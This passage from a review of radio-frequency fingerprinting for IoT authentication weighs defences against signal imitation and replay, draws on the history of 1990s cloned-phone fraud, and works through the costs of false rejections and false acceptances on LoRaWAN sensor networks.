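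The study's table and text disagree about the percentage of frames the threshold rejected. The table gives 21.19% for frames that repeated the training data and 5.13% for frames with random data, while the text reverses the two figures. The text is more likely to be correct. Without a threshold, the network assigned 48.03% of the random frames to device 3. With the threshold, it assigned 52.4% of the random frames that passed to device 3. If the threshold had rejected only 5.13% of the random frames, device 3 would have received 49.7% of all random frames, more than it did without the threshold. That is impossible if both results come from the same signals and network, because a threshold can only remove signals. With 21.19% rejected, the share is 41.3%, which is possible.

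If the text is right, a thief with device 4's key who sent repeated frames would have passed 94.4% of the time, compared with 98.1% without the threshold. The researchers say that the network rejected few genuine signals but give no figures. They tested only one threshold and one attacking radio. A stricter threshold might have stopped more attacks but also refused more genuine packets.

Other methods of rejection use more of the network's output. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe OpenMax, which multiplies each device's score z_k by a confidence ω_k and moves the rest of the score to an extra label for unknown devices:

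z′_k = ω_k · z_k for each of the K devices

z′_(K+1) = z_1·(1 − ω_1) + … + z_K·(1 − ω_K)

In the earlier example, a gateway gave an unenrolled device the scores 1, 4, 0 and −1 and accepted it as B with a probability of 93%. Suppose the confidence for B is 0.4, because the signal lies far from B's usual signals, and the other three confidences are 1. B's score falls to 1.6 and the unknown label gets 2.4. The softmax function then gives "unknown" 55% and B 25%, so the gateway rejects the packet.

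Zhang and colleagues consider this more robust than a threshold on the highest probability. However, the confidence is low only if the signal looks unlike B's. A good imitation would look like B's, so OpenMax defends better against strangers than against impersonators.

### Changing the form of the signal

The Wi-Fi researchers conclude that filtering the network's outputs is not enough, and that the system has to process the signal better before it reaches the network. Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested this idea in a 2026 study of Bluetooth devices. They trained victim networks on five forms of the signal and attacked each with imitations of 12 devices.

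The most successful defence was the phase derivative:

PD[n] = ∠x[n] − ∠x[n−1]

Each I/Q sample x[n] has a phase, ∠x[n], which is the angle of the point (I, Q). The phase derivative is the change in this angle from one sample to the next. Taking this difference cancels any fixed rotation that the channel applies to the whole signal. It keeps the carrier frequency offset, which is part of the fingerprint, because the offset adds the same amount to every difference.

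| Form of the signal | Recognition of genuine devices under changed conditions | Success of the imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Phase derivative | Best | Lowest |
| Difference between the spectra of the signal's two halves | Second | Middling |
| Spectrum with its average level removed | Third | Middling |
| Magnitude, phase and spectrum together | Among the lowest two | High |
| Raw I/Q samples | Among the lowest two | Highest |

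These results suggest that an operator could improve both accuracy and security, without the loss of accuracy that adversarial training can cause. The attacker also succeeded least often against the phase derivative when a radio transmitted the imitations.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui refined their imitations with an attacker's classifier that used raw I/Q samples, which may partly explain why the imitations worked best against victims that also used raw samples. The classifier is probably not the whole explanation, because one of the two versions of their attack does not use it, and the phase derivative resisted that version best too. But neither version took into account which form of the signal the victim used.

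Features designed to resist channel changes do not always prevent imitation. Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how the victim extracted such features and had a colluder to measure them, and the imitation usually succeeded. The two studies also differ in protocol, features and method, so we cannot say how much of the contrast comes from the attacker's knowledge. The natural next test would be to have an attacker design imitations for the phase derivative.

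The phase derivative might also suit LoRa less well than Bluetooth. When a signal is weaker than the noise, the angle of a single sample is mostly random, and subtracting two such angles adds their errors.

Another candidate defence is a feature based on how a device's power amplifier distorts strong signals. *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels* tested it on 20 authorised devices and five rogues that claimed their identities. The paper reports that the feature detected the rogues much better than a conventional spectrogram did. It calls this an impersonation attack, but it describes the rogues as claiming another device's identity, not as copying its distortions. The test therefore supports using the feature to catch copied addresses.

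### Combining packets and receivers

A gateway can also wait for several packets and average the results. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this on ten LoRa devices in *Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for Security in Low-Cost IoT Devices*. Combining packets raised accuracy by more than 20% when the signal was weak. They measured only how well the system recognised genuine devices.

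Averaging reduces random noise, including the noise in an attacker's signal. In the earlier example, a fingerprint is a single number, packets scatter with a standard deviation of one unit, and the gateway accepts anything within 3 units of the stored value. Averaging four packets halves the scatter.

| Distance of the forger's average from the stored value | Forgeries accepted, one packet | Forgeries accepted, average of four |
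|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 units | 84.1% | 97.7% |

Averaging over packets therefore helps the gateway reject a poor imitation, but it also makes a good one succeed more reliably unless the gateway narrows the range it accepts. The gateway can narrow this range because averages of genuine packets also vary less, but it must still leave room for the device's own drift.

Smailes and colleagues tested SatIQ against an actual replay attack. It made fewer errors when it compared each message with 16 stored examples instead of one, and most of the gain came from the first few. The equal error rate fell to 9.7% with four examples and 7.8% with eight. This method needs more stored messages but no extra new ones when it makes a decision, so it would not make a sensor wait.

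Waiting for more signal also creates a security risk. *The Day-After-Tomorrow* (2023) warns that a system that judges a long stretch of signal as a whole can miss a short intrusion within it. It therefore recommends using fingerprints on slow IoT links only as an additional layer alongside cryptography.

LoRa networks could instead combine predictions from several receivers, because multiple gateways often receive the same packet. *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2022) tested this approach. At two positions where each receiver alone was about 60% accurate, combining predictions improved accuracy by more than 10%. The gain was smaller at nearby positions, where each receiver was already over 85% accurate. This experiment also measured recognition without an attacker.

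Two findings suggest that using several receivers would make an attack harder. Kim's group found that a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel did not mislead others, and Rehman's replays passed at only some receivers. An operator could require every receiver to agree, but if three receivers each refused 8.8% of genuine packets independently, the network would refuse 24% of them. Averaging the predictions avoids much of this loss but lets a large error at one receiver influence the result. Testing either rule would require an attacker who knows that the network uses several receivers.

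### Proposals without test results

Zhang and colleagues recommend freshness checks and challenges in their theoretical framework and also suggest unpredictable pilot signals, but they did not test any of these defences.

A fresh challenge should work well against replay, because an old recording cannot contain the right answer. The Bluetooth attacker, however, could put any message into an imitated signal, so a challenge would stop that attacker only if the answer also depended on a secret key. Anyone who had stolen the key could still answer correctly. LoRaWAN would gain little from a challenge, since its frame counter already exposes old packets.

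Challenges also require the device to listen and reply, which uses battery power and may require new software. Fingerprinting would then lose its main attraction for old equipment, which is that the devices don't need to be changed. Unpredictable pilots would also make fingerprinting harder for many LoRa systems, which rely on the unchanging preamble, because the hardware's effects are harder to isolate in a signal that varies.

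Smailes and colleagues suggest protecting the stored fingerprints. If a system updates them to follow a device's drift, an attacker who can influence the updates may gradually get it to learn the attacker's fingerprint instead. This risk matters for designs such as Cherniavskyi's prototype, which adjusts a device's profile after every accepted exchange. Smailes and colleagues propose that operators start updates by hand, or that the system choose at random from recent messages. They did not test these remedies, but they found that stricter acceptance thresholds slowed such manipulation and, when strict enough, prevented it. With stricter thresholds, the system would also refuse more packets from devices that had really drifted.

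### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

A mathematical guarantee would avoid the need to try every attack. The main method for large neural networks is randomised smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) tested on images. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and chooses the most frequent label. If that label wins with a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B, no added perturbation smaller than

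R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, R is about 1.28σ. The guarantee covers every attack of that size, including adaptive ones. Because the system estimates the probabilities from samples, it holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

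More noise allows a larger R but makes the input harder to recognise. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, tried to ease this tradeoff for networks that recognise a signal's modulation type. They found that perturbations spread over more frequencies than the signals, so they combined the noise with a filter that removes high frequencies. This raised accuracy under attack by an average of about 19% for the single-step method and 18% for projected gradient descent. They classified 10,000 noisy copies of the signal to calculate each guarantee, which would be a heavy load for a gateway that had to do so for every packet.

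No certified results for radio fingerprints appear to exist yet. Smailes and colleagues mention smoothing as a possible defence for satellite fingerprints but did not test it. Fingerprints are probably harder to protect than modulation types because they consist of much smaller differences. The slight noise used in *HidePrint* was enough to hide them, so smoothing could destroy the information it is meant to protect. A filter might do the same, since Hamdaoui and Elmaghbub found useful traces of the hardware in frequencies just outside LoRa's channel.

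Even a successful certificate would cover only part of the threat. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, notes that smoothing guarantees apply to additive perturbations. An impersonator, however, sends a new signal that need not be close to any genuine packet. If the classifier already accepts that signal as device B's, smoothing may certify the wrong answer.

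## What field use shows and what a wrong decision costs

Researchers choose both the attacker and the defence in a laboratory test, but a working network faces people who profit from getting in. Its record can therefore provide evidence that a test cannot. The best-documented case is analogue mobile phones, which operators protected with radio fingerprints in the 1990s, two decades before neural networks became the usual method.

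### Cloned phones in the 1990s

Analogue phones identified themselves by sending their serial numbers unencrypted. Criminals captured the numbers with scanners and programmed them into other phones, and the victims were billed for the calls. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, put the cost of cloning and similar frauds at about $800 million a year by 1995.

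Fingerprinting appealed to operators because it required no change to the phones. In the system described in Urgent Communications' *Fight cellular cloning with a fraud control system*, equipment measured how quickly and evenly a phone's signal rose to full power at the start of a call, and how its frequency settled. A computer compared these measurements with the record for that phone's serial number, and the system disconnected the call if they differed too much. It was therefore not enough for a phone to resemble the record more closely than any other phone did.

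Two American companies sold such systems. In *Two Firms Take Advantage of RF Fingerprinting Opportunities*, Gregson (1997) reported that about 2,200 of roughly 30,000 analogue cell sites in the United States had the equipment at the end of 1996. One of the companies, Corsair, later claimed that its system had prevented more than 300 million fraudulent calls in the United States and 11 other countries, according to RCR Wireless' *PhonePrint system logs milestone*.

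Fingerprinting seems to have worked against phone fraud. *Telecom System Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, credits it with nearly eliminating the cloning of Vodafone's analogue phones in Britain. Urgent Communications reports that Corsair's system reduced fraud by as much as 85% where operators installed it. These results are better evidence than a laboratory score because the criminals had a strong incentive to beat the system.

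However, operators used several defences at once. Vodafone also looked for suspicious calling patterns, and Cellular One, which used Corsair's system in Chicago, offered its customers PINs and phones with secret codes. *Fraud Shows First Decline* (Gregson, 1998) reported that the American industry association attributed the decline in fraud to an "arsenal of containment tools rather than a single magic bullet". These accounts do not show how much of the decline was due to fingerprints.

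The size of the decline is also uncertain. In November 1998 the association expected fraud losses of just under $200 million for the year, while a fraud manager at the operator AirTouch put them at $450 million. In *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?*, Gregson (1999) explained that operators had no standard way to count fraud and sometimes recorded it as bad debt. Falling call prices also made each stolen call look cheaper. These doubts apply more to fraud as a whole than to cloning, which had clearly decreased.

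None of these accounts gives a false acceptance or false rejection rate. Neither rate can be worked out from Corsair's count of 300 million disconnected calls, which would include genuine customers cut off by mistake. Somebody probably did measure performance, because the 1998 *Form 10-K* of Corsair's competitor, Cellular Technical Services Company, reports that some customers paid only when the system met agreed criteria. The product description in that annual report to investors does not include the results.

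### Where the fraud went, and what replaced fingerprints

Clarke and colleagues found little sign that criminals had switched to other kinds of phone fraud. Some moved elsewhere, however. A security manager at a small operator in Georgia complained that protection in larger markets was pushing crime into unprotected ones, according to RCR Wireless' *With Help of Authentication, Wireless Fraud Is on the Decline* (1997). An operator in southern Louisiana had the same experience and bought Corsair's system in response, according to RCR Wireless' *Corsair Provides PhonePrint Solution to MobileTel*.

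These criminals could use a cloned phone wherever nobody checked fingerprints, so they did not have to imitate one. A LoRaWAN operator that checked fingerprints at only some of its gateways might have the same problem, since a thief could transmit near one of the others.

Cryptographic authentication eventually replaced fingerprinting. Newer phones contained a secret key and used it to answer a challenge from the network. By 1997, AT&T Wireless had this authentication in 105 markets and fingerprinting in only four others. Participants at an industry conference that year called authentication the easiest and cheapest method to introduce. As customers switched to digital phones, operators removed the fingerprinting equipment, and the last contract for one of the two systems expired at the end of 2001, according to Cellular Technical Services Company's *Form 10-K* (2002).

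Fingerprints thus served as a stopgap for equipment without keys. LoRaWAN devices already have keys, so experience from the 1990s is less informative about adding fingerprints to a network that uses cryptography. According to RCR Wireless' *Corsair to Develop TDMA Fraud Device*, Corsair planned to offer its system for digital phones as a "complement to digital authentication", but we can't tell from the plan how well the combination would have worked.

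Cost also limited the use of fingerprints. Anderson calls the technique expensive because operators had to modify their base stations. Corsair said its system left base-station equipment unaffected, but either way operators needed additional hardware at their cell sites. An official of the industry association told Gregson that a small operator might see no reason to buy $10,000 worth of equipment to solve a $2,000 problem. A utility that reads water meters over LoRaWAN could reasonably make the same calculation.

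### Current uses and trials

The clearest commercial offer today is military. Precise Systems, an American defence contractor, sells software for training models to recognise individual transmitters, and a platform that runs them "within deployed systems". The platform can run one or more models, according to the company's *Emitter Fingerprinting* (2026). These product descriptions show that neural fingerprinting is for sale, but they do not establish how often it is wrong.

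Military identification is also a different task from access control. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Hiles and Ahmad, 2025) lists signals intelligence and electronic surveillance among the uses of fingerprinting, alongside device authentication. An intelligence analyst can treat an uncertain match as one clue among several, but a gateway has to accept or refuse each packet.

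Organisations could also use fingerprinting to check phones for tampering before issuing them. AIP Publishing described a laboratory test bed for this purpose in February 2026, and one of the developers suggested using it for phones meant for military commanders and senior officials. The developers still need standard test conditions and a larger library of trusted phones that covers differences between manufacturing batches. The finished method would still test phones under controlled conditions, which avoids many of the problems a gateway faces.

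*Presenting Cross-Environment Wi-Fi RFFI at Mobile World Congress 2026 Barcelona* (Yin, 2026) describes a live demonstration of neural fingerprinting that identified Wi-Fi dongles in real time at a trade fair. A laptop and a software-defined radio were enough to do this outside the laboratory. The demonstration used only nine dongles from three brands, so it cannot show how many errors a network of thousands would produce. Visitors asked about this and about how to integrate the system into existing networks.

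Work on radio authentication for 5G and 6G is still mostly research. The results listed on CORDIS, the EU's research database, for ROBUST-6G, a European project on the security of future mobile networks, include threat analyses and a paper on authenticating users by their radio channel instead of their hardware. Heriot-Watt University received £166,000 for a project on hardware fingerprints that ran from July 2024 to March 2026. Neither project provides error rates from a working network.

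*An Overview of Challenges To Long-Term Sustainability and Scalability* (2024) states that fingerprinting for the Internet of Things has remained "limited to academia". In *The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, Aziz, Huso and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 276 papers. They consider the gap between laboratory performance and real-world deployment to be the field's most important unresolved problem, and they name no network that uses a neural fingerprint to decide which devices to admit.

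### The missing record of attacks

A brief search found no public report of anyone evading a deployed neural fingerprinting system. This is weak evidence that such systems are secure, because few seem to be in use and military users have good reason to keep failures secret.

Suppose ten systems each ran for a year with a 20% chance of being evaded, and one evasion in ten became public. Each system would have a 2% chance of a public report, and the chance of no reports about any of them would be 0.98^10, or about 82%. We would probably see no reports even though, on average, two of the ten systems would have been evaded.

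The assumption that most evasions stay hidden is realistic. A forged signal that passes the check looks like a genuine one in the system's records, so the operator may learn of it only through another sign, such as an impossible meter reading. Phone companies had a similar problem. In *Fraud Finds New Face in Identification Theft*, Gregson (2001) quotes a supplier of fraud-prevention software who complained that operators would not share information and that the only hard figures were for "the amounts identified and caught".

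### What a wrong decision does in each role

The damage from an error depends on whether the fingerprint is the sole authenticator, a second factor or only an alarm.

| Role | The check accepts a rogue packet | The check refuses a genuine packet |
|---|---|---|
| Sole authenticator | The intruder gets in | The network loses a reading |
| Second factor | The intruder gets in only with a valid key | The network loses a reading despite the valid key |
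| Alarm | The alarm stays silent, and a packet with a valid key gets in | The reading arrives, but the operator has a false alarm to investigate |

If a rogue radio passes the fingerprint check one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an intruder who sends 24 packets has a 92% chance of passing at least once. If the fingerprint is the sole authenticator, that one accepted packet may be enough to plant a false reading. If the fingerprint is a second factor, an intruder without the key fails, but one who has stolen the key has the same 92% chance of getting a packet accepted.

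If a fingerprint check only raises an alarm, it lets all of the thief's packets in, but the thief has to pass every check to remain unnoticed. With a one in 10 chance of passing each check, the chance of passing 24 independent checks is one in 10^24. An error rate too high for blocking intruders therefore works very well for an alarm, provided that the operator investigates every mismatch.

However, the attempts may not be independent. In the Wi-Fi test described earlier, the network gave 98% of an outsider's repeated frames the same label. If one rogue radio in ten resembles the target closely enough to pass every time, a thief with such a radio gets in whatever role the fingerprint check plays, and never sets off the alarm. The operator might then be worse off than without an alarm, if hearing nothing makes them slower to replace a stolen key.

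### False rejections on a network of a thousand sensors

False rejections are a problem even if nobody attacks. Imagine a network of 1,000 sensors that each send one packet an hour. If the fingerprint check refuses 2.4% of genuine packets, the number of refusals is

1,000 × 24 × 0.024 = 576 a day

or about four a week for each sensor. A rate of 2.4% would be good by the standards of the LoRa tests described earlier, many of which had more errors when conditions changed.

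The operator could reduce the number by deciding on three packets at a time and going with the majority. A genuine device then fails only if the check refuses at least two of its three packets. With p = 0.024 and independent errors, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0017

The network makes 8,000 such decisions a day, so about 14 would be wrong. If each wrong decision discards all three packets, the network loses about 41 readings instead of 576. But a sensor's first reading has to wait two hours for the third.

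Drift undermines this calculation because it concentrates errors in a few devices. A sensor refused because its fingerprint has changed since enrolment will probably be refused again an hour later. The table shows the effect of distributing the same 576 refused packets differently across devices.

| Source of the 576 refused packets | Wrong majority decisions a day |
|---|---|
| Random errors, spread evenly over all 1,000 sensors | 14 |
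| Half from 12 sensors that always fail, half random | 99 |
| All from 24 sensors that always fail | 192 |

In the last case, voting saves nothing. The network still loses all 576 readings, and 24 sensors have in effect disappeared from it.

Temperature, a moved antenna or a restart can cause lasting changes in a radio's fingerprint. Aziz and colleagues describe experiments in which a software-defined radio's fingerprint could change each time the radio reloaded its internal configuration. If a sensor behaved the same way, it might fail every check until its next restart.

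If a failed fingerprint check only raises an alarm, the network keeps its readings, but someone has to deal with the alarms. At five minutes each, 576 alarms a day take 48 hours of work, or six people working eight-hour shifts. If a thief also sends 24 packets a day with a stolen key and fails the check nine times out of ten, this adds about 22 real alarms, so fewer than 4% of all alarms are real. With majority votes and independent errors, more than a third would be real. But if the false alarms come from 24 drifted sensors, only about 4% would be real even with voting.

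### The pressure to loosen the rule

The easiest way to get rid of false rejections is to accept looser matches, but this also means accepting more forgeries. The table applies the earlier example of a one-number fingerprint, with a forger 4 units from the stored value, to the network of 1,000 sensors.

| Largest distance accepted | Genuine packets refused a day | Forged packets accepted |
|---|---|---|
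| 2.26 units | 576 | 4% |
| 2.81 units | 120 | 12% |
| 3.29 units | 24 | 24% |

Loosening the rule eliminates 96% of the refusals but makes a forged packet about six times as likely to pass. The operator will see fewer missing readings and complaints the next morning, but won't notice the weaker security until somebody attacks, and might not notice it even then.

The published accounts of the phone systems do not describe how operators set their thresholds, so they cannot confirm that this happened in the 1990s. They do show that operators weighed security against its cost. The AirTouch manager quoted by Gregson in 1998 doubted that fraud losses would fall far below 1% of revenue, because management would put less effort into reducing them once they reached that level.

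An operator could instead keep the threshold and re-enrol the drifted sensors, which would not make the other sensors easier to imitate. But a stolen key in another radio can produce the same steady mismatches as a drifted sensor, especially if the thief has disabled the original. An operator who re-enrols a sensor remotely might therefore enrol the thief's radio. Somebody has to visit the sensor to rule this out.
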